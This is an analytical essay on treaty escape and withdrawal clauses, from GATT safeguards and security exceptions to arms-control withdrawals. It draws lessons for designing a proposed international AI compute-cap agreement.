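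The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous alternative is available. If people who want to build a weapon can use an unprotected model from another company, they have less reason to get around OpenAI's protections. Keeping those protections at full strength would then inconvenience legitimate users without preventing much harm.

The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). The obvious worry is a race to the bottom. Suppose five companies all had the same clause, and a sixth released a powerful model with weak safeguards. Each of the five could then lower its own safeguards to just above the sixth company's level. If they kept to OpenAI's fourth condition, none would fall below that level, but the least careful company in the industry would be the one setting it.

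Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's equivalent framework, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will do the most advanced work. Critics reply that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and that competitors will nearly always be close enough to justify carrying on. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run shows that it may still pause by choice.

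A trigger based on a company's lead is harder to check than one based on a rival's release, because it requires comparing models, including unreleased ones. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggests how much people could disagree about that comparison. Also, if the top four companies are within a few weeks of each other, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop. A treaty clause that freed every state without a clear lead would bind at most one state.

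## Who judges an escape, and what does the escaping state owe?

AI companies judge for themselves when their own escape clauses apply. If a treaty gave governments the same freedom, each would suspect the others of inventing excuses to escape. Negotiators can require the escaping state to compensate the others, give its reasons, or submit those reasons to outside review. Trade negotiators have used all three since the 1940s, but have considerably changed how they combine them.

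### Felt hats and unforeseen developments

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 set the rules for most world trade until the WTO took over in 1995, and its text still applies. Article XIX lets a government temporarily break a tariff promise if unforeseen developments and the promise itself cause a surge of imports that seriously injures domestic producers, or threatens to. The government must first give written notice and consult the main exporting countries. If they cannot agree, it may still go ahead, and the exporters may then withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions", which in practice means raising their own tariffs on a similar amount of trade. In critical circumstances, the government can act first and consult immediately afterwards.

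In an early test, the United States withdrew a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats, and Czechoslovakia complained. A working party of GATT members reported in 1951, and the WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* reproduces its reasoning. Every member except the United States agreed that a development is unforeseen if the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it. A change in hat fashions did not qualify, but the negotiators could not have known how strongly the new fashion would affect competition, so the working party accepted the American claim.

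The evidence of serious injury was inconclusive. The working party noted that it could not question hat makers and witnesses as the American authorities could. It gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt and found against Czechoslovakia.

An AI treaty would face similar difficulties. Its members would all expect AI to improve, so a government claiming to be surprised would have to argue that a particular advance was larger than expected. Reviewers would also know less than the government they were reviewing. If they gave it the benefit of the doubt, most claims would probably succeed.

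### How compensation gave way to proof

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a price agreed in advance prevents abuse. But Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at McGill University, found in a 2009 article that compensation was common only in the 1950s and that governments gradually abandoned it. They replaced it with an appeal to exception, in which a government has to show that it faces exceptional circumstances.

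His explanation, in *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility* (Pelc 2016), is that the main existing account of escape clauses conflicts with the domestic reasons countries sign trade agreements. If a government joins partly so that it can refuse its own lobbies, a clause that lets it pay its way out makes refusing harder. The steel industry gets its tariff, and other exporters or consumers bear the cost of compensation. A requirement to prove need is harder for a lobby to satisfy. *The Bad News* (Pelc 2016) also finds that the mere availability of an unconstrained escape clause acts as a tax on trade, because traders cannot be sure that the promised tariff will last.

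Because the clause was demanding, governments went around it. From the 1970s, importing countries asked exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily", which avoided Article XIX altogether. Japan's trade ministry, METI, attributes this partly to the article's unclear conditions. The WTO lists cars, steel and semiconductors among the products affected. Two AI powers could similarly quietly agree to overlook each other's oversized training runs.

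The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, banned these arrangements and tightened the official route. A safeguard is a temporary import restriction under Article XIX, and the main rules are these:

- National authorities must investigate in public, hear importers and exporters, and publish their reasons. They must find "a significant overall impairment" of the industry and may not count harm from other causes.
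- A safeguard may last four years, or eight with an extension. If it lasts more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals.
- The government may not restrict the same product again for as long as the first safeguard lasted, and for at least two years. This is the waiting period that Bagwell and Staiger analysed.
- The government must consult affected exporters about compensation. If they have not agreed within 30 days, the exporters may retaliate, but not during the first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.
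- Where delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, a government may impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days. It should refund the money if the investigation finds no injury.

Because retaliation is delayed for three years, a government with a valid case can often escape without facing any. The delay was meant to make the official route more attractive, but Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, observed that governments still made little use of that route.

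The time limit on safeguards is binding. The European Union's steel safeguard, which began in 2018, reached its eight-year maximum on 30 June 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace it with a much smaller duty-free quota and a 50 percent tariff on anything above it. The Commission relied on another GATT article, which lets members renegotiate their tariff promises permanently. A government that has used up its escape may therefore still want the protection and look for another legal basis.

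### The American steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on many steel products for a planned three years. The US International Trade Commission had investigated and found serious injury, so Washington had followed the required steps. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained, and talks on compensation failed.

On 10 November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal for trade disputes, upheld the main findings against the tariffs because the American reasons for them were inadequate. The Commission had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments had led to the surge in imports. It had also counted imports from Canada and Mexico when it assessed the injury, although Bush then exempted both countries from the tariffs.

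Because the steel tariffs broke the rules, the three-year protection from retaliation no longer applied. The European Union was ready to impose tariffs in mid-December on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including products from politically important states. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, saying they had achieved their purpose.

The review worked in that a powerful state, the United States, ended its tariffs. But they had been in force for more than twenty months, and the United States owed nothing for that period because WTO remedies apply only to the future. The legal commentary *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT* describes a natural tension between the delay on retaliation and the dispute procedure. The delay applies only if the safeguard is lawful, but exporters may have to litigate for well over a year to find out whether it is.

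By the end of 2003, every government that had defended a safeguard through to a WTO ruling had lost. A standard that nobody can meet encourages governments to use another GATT clause that has fewer conditions.

### The security exception

Article XXI of GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed situations, including trade in weapons and fissionable materials and "war or other emergency in international relations". A government may also withhold any information if it considers that disclosing it would harm its security. The article requires neither notice nor compensation and sets no time limit.

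*The Evolving Design of Flexibility* (2016), another chapter of Pelc's book, points out that governments adopt safeguards before anyone challenges them but invoke GATT's general exceptions, such as the one for public health, after someone complains. Governments have generally used the security exception as a defence against complaints too.

For decades no panel ruled on whether the words "which it considers" made the whole exception self-judging. Then Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia replied that a WTO panel could not review a security measure, and the United States agreed.

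In April 2019 the panel disagreed. It held that a government decides for itself what is necessary, but that a panel can check objectively whether there was a war or other emergency and whether the government acted during it. The government must also state its security interests in good faith, and its measures must at least plausibly protect them. Russia won under this test. It had said very little about the emergency, but the panel could treat the conflict with Ukraine as public knowledge.

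The United States lost under the same approach. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. In December 2022 panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found no emergency in international relations that could justify the tariffs. The United States rejected the rulings, repeated that only it could judge its own security, and said it would keep the tariffs.

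In January 2023 the United States appealed the rulings to the Appellate Body, which it had disabled in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new members. A ruling under appeal has no legal effect, so the appeals suspended the rulings indefinitely. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute appeal procedure among themselves, but the United States does not take part.

Several governments had treated the steel tariffs as safeguards in disguise and retaliated at once. In 2023 a panel ruled against China's retaliation because the United States had acted under the security exception, so the safeguard rules did not apply. Turkey lost a similar case. By calling the tariffs security measures, the United States had removed other countries' right to rebalance under the Agreement on Safeguards. China could only appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.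 When Trump raised the steel tariff to 25 percent again in March 2025 and to 50 percent in June, India notified the WTO that it intended to retaliate under the safeguard rules, and the United States replied that the tariffs were security measures.

Every part of an AI treaty would concern security. If the treaty had both a conditional escape clause and a general security exception, no government would bother to meet the clause's conditions. The drafters would have to leave the exception out or state that it does not cover the compute cap.

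### Emergencies under human rights treaties

Under human rights treaties, a state that suspends rights must give reasons and face review, but it does not compensate other states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights (called "derogation") in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must immediately tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends. Some protections, including the ban on torture, cannot be suspended, which is a precedent for an upper limit on training that no escape clause could lift.

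In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied derogations and states of emergency around the world from 1976 to 2007. Derogations came mainly from democracies where voters could remove the government and courts could overrule it. Most other governments that declared emergencies did not file them. According to the study, a derogation gives a government time and legal breathing space from its voters, courts and interest groups, and lets it assure them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, so a government that fears none of these groups has little reason to file one.

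A state's own courts can judge its escape, as Britain's did. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention disproportionate and discriminatory, since British suspects remained free. Parliament replaced the power a few months later.

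The study suggests that a duty to publish reasons would constrain Washington more than Beijing. American courts, legislators and companies could use a published statement against their own government, and Chinese ones mostly could not. American negotiators would probably notice this and ask for an outside reviewer.

### Revealing the reason for an escape

A government can fairly easily publish a steel industry's losses, but the more serious the surprise, the less it may be willing to disclose. Suppose it wants to exceed the cap because its intelligence agency has found a hidden data centre in a state outside the treaty. Publishing the evidence could expose the source. Or suppose its own researchers have found a method that makes small systems much more dangerous, and it wants a large system to prepare a defence. If it described the method convincingly, other laboratories could copy it.

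The Agreement on Safeguards has a workable rule for milder cases. A company can give confidential information to the investigators, who may ask for a public summary. If they find the secrecy unjustified and the company still refuses to publish or summarise the information, they may disregard it unless other sources confirm it. An AI treaty could similarly let a government keep its evidence from the public, but give no weight to evidence that the government would not show to any reviewer.

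The draft by Scher and colleagues partly provides for this. Its technical body may give the parties only a summary of its test results, and no party can access another's model without the owner's permission. But the technical body must also give the United States and China, unfiltered, all the information it receives or generates that bears on compliance. If France showed its evidence to the technical body, both countries would see it, and if either of those two did so, its main rival would see it.

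Reviewers could learn less and still be useful. Britain and Norway have developed an "information barrier" for nuclear disarmament, a device that would measure a warhead and display only whether it matched the declared type. For AI, inspectors might run an agreed test inside the government's own facility and take away only the answer, such as whether the system could carry out a specified cyberattack. This would work for confirming a capability the government already has, but it would help much less in confirming intelligence about somebody else's data centre.

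### What could the payment be?

Copying trade retaliation would be a mistake. In trade, retaliation hurts the escaping country's exporters, who then press their government to stop. In AI, a "substantially equivalent" suspension would mean the injured state doing its own training run above the cap, which would double the number of dangerous systems. The escaping state should therefore compensate others in another way, and three options have some promise.

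A duty to share safety results would be the easiest to agree on. The escaping state would publish what it learned about controlling the larger system, which would help everybody, including countries with no say in the agreement. But the state would give up little, and other governments could not easily tell whether it had held back the best results. The duty would do little to discourage false claims, but it is still worth requiring.

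Giving the other parties access to the new system on the same terms as the escaping state addresses the lasting advantage more directly, because it reduces that state's lead. But they might receive a weaker version without knowing it, and if the system could help design a weapon, access would spread the danger. Supervised use for agreed purposes, such as medicine or finding software flaws, would be safer but less useful to them.

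Idle chips are the easiest form of compensation to check, because inspectors can see whether a data centre is running. Suppose a state trains a system with 10^28 FLOP under a cap of 10^27, on a cluster that performs 10^26 FLOP a day. To give up as much computation as it used above the cap, 9 × 10^27 FLOP, it would have to leave the cluster idle for 90 days. That is probably too little for a run that used ten times the cap, so the parties might require the state to give up three times the excess, which would take 270 days. The state could place chips under seal as a deposit before the run started, so that nobody would have to make it idle them afterwards.

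Idle chips would be a lighter burden for a country with many spare data centres than for one with few. The parties could correct for this by setting the number of idle chips as a share of each country's total computing capacity.

### Ten days to decide

A safeguard ruling can take well over a year because a tariff does its harm gradually and a government can remove it, but an AI training run may finish within months. The table below uses the same invented run and assumes that the state gives notice on the day the run starts and that another party objects that day. The deadlines on days 2 to 6 come from Scher and colleagues' draft, which halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit for answering questions.

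| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts, with notice, and another party objects |
| 2 | The state has acknowledged the objection (limit of 36 hours) |
| 5 | The state must have explained itself |
| 6 | Inspectors can enter, if the Executive Council approved an inspection on day 5 |
| 10 | The run passes the cap of 10^27 FLOP |
| 100 | The run is complete |
| 200 | A provisional safeguard tariff would have to end |
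| 600 | The Appellate Body's ruling on steel, counted from the start of the tariffs |

The run stays under the cap for its first ten days, so reviewers could reach a provisional decision before any breach. They could do so only if the treaty requires notice when the run starts and inspectors can see the run's planned size. A cluster twice as fast would reach the cap in five days.

If the decision came later, the treaty would need a remedy similar to refunding a provisional tariff. The state could keep the finished system locked under joint supervision until the review ended and delete it if the claim failed. Deletion would undo less than a refund does, because the researchers would keep what they had learned and a hidden copy would be very hard to find.

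Choosing the reviewer is harder than setting the timetable. In the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. If the Council also judged escapes by consensus, the default rule would settle every contested case. The escaping country could protect itself with its own vote if an escape stood unless the Council overturned it, but if an escape lapsed unless the Council confirmed it, its rival could end the escape by withholding consent.

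GATT also has a waiver, for which a member must ask the others' permission. Approval takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and that majority must include more than half of the members. In the imaginary treaty with 22 members, fifteen votes would be enough even if everybody voted, so the United States and China together could not block a waiver. Neither would be likely to accept that rule for a limit on its own laboratories.

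A standing panel seems more realistic. Each power could name some of its experts in advance, and together they could choose others from third countries, with security clearances arranged before any crisis. The panel could not force a major power to stop, but its finding could have automatic consequences, such as the loss of the sealed chips, just as the steel ruling allowed Europe to retaliate. A government that lost could still threaten to leave under a supreme-interests clause, so the penalty would have to be limited.

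### Statements and reviews under Article XII

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets rules on reasons and review for "Protective Actions", which are much more drastic than exceeding a cap. A party may take them against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facility. Except in urgent cases, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

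When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the party must publish a statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, and states the conditions for stopping. It must also commit to stopping once those conditions are met. It must end the action when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the other side verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the acting party concludes that the threat is over.

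The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can require extra monitoring, make the party that acted give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions against that party. The acting party owes no compensation, and the other parties promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over a measured action that meets the requirements.

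Published conditions for stopping are the most useful part, because the target knows what would end the attack and others can see if the attacker keeps adding demands. The rest is weaker. The United States or China would help judge its own airstrike, and the review would come after the damage. A state outside the treaty has not promised to refrain from reprisals, and many governments would reject the draft's claim that self-defence covers pre-emptive strikes on a data centre. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

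The same statement would suit an ordinary escape from a compute cap if it also stated the planned size of the run, the date of return to the cap, and the plan for the finished system. Publishing these details would reveal much less than publishing the reason for the escape. Inspectors could check the size and the date even if the reason were disclosed only to the panel.

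## When have states used their right to withdraw?

A government that expects to lose such a review, or wants to escape a limit permanently, can leave the treaty instead. In arms control, it usually does so under a supreme-interests clause. The clause dates from 1963, and its history helps explain why it does little to restrain a departing state.

### A clause settled in translation

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to finish the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which followed a failed moratorium on nuclear testing. France was still testing, and the United States expected China to start. The United States wanted the right to withdraw if tests by a country outside the treaty became dangerous.

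According to *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004), the negotiators discussed three grounds for leaving: a violation by a member, a threatening test by a non-member, and a test that nobody could trace. Other governments could have tried to verify each of these events.

The Soviet draft referred only to "extraordinary circumstances". On 19 July the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, asked to replace this with a reference to a nuclear explosion in a prohibited environment. He also wanted a time limit, so that no state could cite an explosion from the distant past to justify leaving. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied that this singled out possible violators, and that any state could withdraw anyway as a sovereign right. Harriman hinted that the issue might end the talks, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223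 from Moscow, July 19*.

Washington told him to hold firm, arguing that the Soviet wording would create a "totally illusory arrangement" that a party could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason, and that the Senate would reject it (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

By 22 July the Soviet text tied the events that would justify withdrawal to the treaty's contents. Harriman accepted the Russian wording unchanged and asked only that the English translation use "events" instead of "circumstances" and "subject matter" instead of "contents" (State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*). The final text, reproduced by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, lets a party leave on three months' notice "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", have jeopardised its supreme interests.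 The United States had secured a link to nuclear matters but had given up the specific, observable trigger.

### "If it decides"

The words "if it decides" make the clause self-judging. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser in 1963, later concluded that under the same wording in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the withdrawing party alone decides whether the events are extraordinary, relate to the treaty and threaten that party's supreme interests.

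The drafters of the NPT copied the clause and added two duties. A departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and describe the events it believes have put its interests at risk. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if a party had violated the treaty or a non-member was supplying nuclear weapons to another state. Nigeria proposed a list of grounds, including frustration of the treaty's aims. Nielsen and Simpson report that the two superpowers preferred to leave the limits on withdrawal vague.

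The vague wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause helped bring in reluctant members. West Germany and Italy feared being left without nuclear weapons if NATO dissolved, and the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, mentioned NATO's dissolution as a possible ground for withdrawal. Naming that event in the treaty would have embarrassed the alliance.

A duty to give reasons still has some effect, because a government must present a case that others can criticise. Under the NPT, the Security Council can discuss that case but cannot veto the withdrawal. The WTO panel that examined Russia's security claim could check whether an emergency existed, but the NPT gives no body that task.

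### Waiting periods and notice periods

Some treaties set a waiting period during which no party may give notice of withdrawal. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) combines the waiting and notice periods into the "effective commitment period", the time a treaty would still bind a state that tried to leave the day after ratifying it. The table applies this measure to a treaty that has just entered into force.

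| Treaty | Waiting period | Notice period | Effective commitment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | None | 3 months | 3 months |
| NPT, 1968 | None | 3 months | 3 months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | None | 6 months, or until the end of a war | At least 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 3 years | 12 months | 4 years |

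The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect on 4 November 2016. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not give notice until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. The United States rejoined under his successor, Joe Biden, after 107 days outside the agreement.

The Paris Agreement's waiting period delayed a US withdrawal only once. It had long expired when Trump returned to office, so he gave notice in January 2025 and the United States was out a year later, with three years of his term left. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) points out that a state that leaves the underlying UN climate convention also leaves the Paris Agreement. The convention's own waiting period had ended in the 1990s, so Trump could have used this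 faster route in 2017 and left both within a year. Drafters who want a waiting period to hold need to make sure states can't avoid it by leaving a parent treaty.

A notice period can also give a country's own institutions time to object. South Africa announced in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice in March 2017, before the exit took effect. In the United States, a president can in practice withdraw from most treaties without asking Congress, so a notice period mainly gives voters time to object.

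### North Korea and the missing day

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. On 12 March 1993 it became the first state to announce that it would leave, after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had tried and failed to examine suspected nuclear sites. North Korea blamed American military threats and accused the agency of bias. The CIA's director thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for at least one bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

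North Korea then spent the notice period negotiating with Washington. On 11 June, one day before the exit was due to take effect, it suspended its withdrawal (*Reprieve but not a pardon*, 1993). In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, later described the episode as a pattern of brinkmanship that had won concessions.

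The deal broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal". Its *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) said that American hostility had gravely threatened the state's supreme interests, and denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons.

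In 2003, North Korea argued that it could leave the NPT with one more day's notice because it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. Under general treaty law, a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect, but the NPT has no provision for pausing one. If pauses were allowed, a state could give notice once, pause it on the last day, and from then on be able to leave with only one day's warning to the other members.

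According to NTI, the more common view is that North Korea's exit took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after its second announcement. The parties have never issued a joint statement to settle the matter. The ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains that the country's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its treaty membership. A valid exit would therefore also have ended the inspectors' right to enter.

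By then the technology was largely in place. North Korea had about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor and a plant that could extract plutonium from them. It had already expelled the inspectors, so even a full three months' notice would have done little to protect the other members.

The Security Council "did nothing", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, wrote that the April date passed "not with a diplomatic bang but a whimper". The Council waited until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, to impose sanctions and demand that the country retract its withdrawal. Ford writes that proposals to deter other states from leaving have made little progress since. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned in 2003 that the withdrawal could lead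 other members to leave, but none did in the next two decades.

### The United States and the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The extraordinary events he cited were the spread of ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction to hostile states and the danger that such states or terrorists would use them against Americans, rather than any Russian violation.

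Technology was a large part of the reason. The treaty allowed each side one small defensive site and banned most mobile systems. By 2001 American interceptors had hit targets in several tests, and in October the Pentagon postponed some tracking tests that might have broken the treaty. Bill Clinton and Bush had both first tried to renegotiate the treaty to allow a limited national missile defence, but Moscow had refused.

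President Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 the two countries signed a short new treaty cutting their deployed warheads. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June. On 14 June Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. On 15 June the United States broke ground on missile silos in Alaska.

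Russia's mild reaction when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 was misleading. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead meant to evade missile defences, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. He had reasons to exaggerate the link, since Russia might have wanted such weapons anyway. But limits on defence and limits on attack had supported each other, so the United States could not drop one and count on keeping the other.

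### The United States and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile had a banned range and accused the United States of breaching the treaty with its launchers in Europe.

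On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing a Russian missile as the extraordinary event that justified withdrawal. It also suspended its own obligations immediately because of Russia's material breach, and Russia then did the same. NATO had already backed the American finding that Russia was in breach, although several European governments regretted losing the treaty.

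President Trump also wanted to withdraw because China had never joined the treaty. Most of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty's limits if China had been a member. The treaty restrained its two members while China could build what it liked, and no clause in it could bring China in.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. It had begun research on such weapons in 2017, which the treaty permitted. As with Japan's *Yamato*, the notice period restricted the banned weapon but not preparations for it. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but in August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

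### Russia's neighbours and the landmine ban

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines has no supreme-interests clause, so a member may leave for any reason, but it must give "a full explanation of the reasons" and six months' notice. If the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends.

Five members that border Russia left after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine:

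- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, and their exits took effect on 27 December.
- Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left on 10 January 2026.
- Poland gave notice on 20 August 2025 and left on 20 February 2026.

All five said that the military threat from Russia had grown and that their armies needed every available means of defence. Russia has never joined the ban and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. New technology played little part, since mines are old, cheap weapons. The governments had come to think they were more likely to need mines.

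The UN Secretary-General and campaigners against mines condemned the withdrawals, and several member states expressed regret. No sanctions followed. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, while it was at war. In June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal, and in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several members objected that Ukraine was still bound. As with Russia's suspension of New START, the treaty formally stayed in force but a member stopped applying it.

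The rule on armed conflict was meant to stop states from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But it also gives a threatened state a reason to withdraw while it is still at peace, as the five neighbours did, if it expects to be unable to withdraw once war begins.

### Insurance and a louder voice

Withdrawals from multilateral treaties are infrequent but ordinary. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counts 1,547 of them between 1945 and 2004. It argues that withdrawal can also support cooperation, whereas legal scholars used to treat it as either a formality or a threat to the law.

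He first argues that an exit clause works as insurance, much as Koremenos says an end date does. If states can leave, more of them will join and they may accept deeper commitments. Withdrawal also differs from cheating because it is public and comes with notice, while violators usually hide what they are doing. Omitting an exit clause does not reliably keep states in. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but Indonesia left in 1965 and returned the next year.

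The second argument is that the right to leave gives a state more say. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after changes it had wanted. A notice period helps because the other members can make an offer before the exit takes effect. North Korea's first notice is a good example, though it also shows why other members might not welcome a state using the threat of exit to gain influence.

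Helfer acknowledges that if leaving is easy, states will threaten it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will invest less in an agreement that may not last. The danger is greater when a state keeps the benefits of an agreement after leaving it. A country that leaves a trade agreement loses its low tariffs, so it has a strong reason to stay even if exit is easy, whereas a country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from what the others do for the climate. A compute cap is more like a climate treaty, because a state that left could build larger systems and would still be safer if the others kept to the cap.

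### Do states leave when the treaty matters most?

The main objection to exit rights is that the supreme-interests clause lets a member leave a weapons ban when the ban matters most, which is when that member wants to build the weapon. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it was close to a bomb, the United States left the ABM Treaty when interceptors began to look practical, and Russia's neighbours left the landmine ban when war seemed possible.

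Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a state has no reason to leave a treaty that doesn't restrict anything it wants to do. Withdrawals are also much more visible than years of restraint. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and the INF Treaty thirty-one, and both held through periods of serious hostility. The clauses are also unlikely to have caused the withdrawals. North Korea had already obstructed inspections, and without Article X it would probably have built its bomb in open violation of the treaty.

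The objection is stronger when one state's exit badly harms the others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two states are considering an agreement worth 2 to each in ordinary conditions. Each has a 10 percent chance that the agreement becomes intolerable for it alone, in which case it loses 30 if it must stay and 3 if it can leave. If one state leaves, the other loses *L*.

| | Value of signing to each state |
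|---|---|
| No exit, and both states comply | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 2 = −1.2 |
| Exit allowed | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × *L* = 1.3 − 0.1*L* |

Neither state signs without an exit clause, but both sign with one as long as *L* is below 13, which is Helfer's insurance argument. Above 13, each state fears the other's exit too much to sign, even though the clause was meant to attract members.

For the landmine ban, *L*, the harm a withdrawal does to the remaining parties, was small, since a Finnish minefield does not endanger Norway. For a compute cap it could be very large if a departing state gained a lasting lead before the others could respond. Removing the withdrawal clause would not remove this danger because, as Finke points out, governments without a lawful exit may cheat. Negotiators could do more by reducing *L*. They could start with the preparations a state makes before its notice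 runs out, since in the cases of the American silos and the cruise missile test, the departing state had finished much of this work by then.

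## What should a state leaving an AI agreement have to do?

Arms-control treaties have let departing states keep their laboratories, factories and staff. Of the three AI proposals that contain withdrawal terms, only one is designed to change this.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | No end date |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme-interests clause | Extraordinary events | Supreme-interests clause |
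| Notice | 12 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Written reasons | Not required | Not specified | Required |
| Duties before leaving | Give up or disable chips and chipmaking equipment | None | None |
| Position after leaving | Still exposed to protective actions | Free of the limits | Free of the limits |

Miotti's proposal is closest to the older treaties. A departing state sends the UN Secretary-General a statement of the events that have jeopardised its interests, and six months later it may train any model. Members also review the compute threshold at least once a year, so a dissatisfied state can argue for a change before it leaves.

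Scher and colleagues would require much more of a departing state. It must give a year's notice and, during that year, help the treaty's technical body and the Executive Council's members certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must move its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines abroad, into Council-approved custody, or permanently disable them. The Outer Space Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also require a year's notice, though no nuclear-armed state has joined the latter. The equipment requirement goes further than any past withdrawal clause that Scher and colleagues readily found. Oddly, a state does not have to give reasons for leaving, although a member must give reasons for bombing someone else's data centre.

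### Why four months or twelve?

The notice periods differ mainly because the drafters imagined different emergencies. Finke has in mind the outsider described earlier, which takes four to twelve months to build a data centre for a training run at the cap. Suppose the outsider finishes in four months and a member gives notice on the day construction begins. A four-month notice period would free the member just as the data centre opens, while a twelve-month period would keep the member bound for another eight months as the outsider trained.

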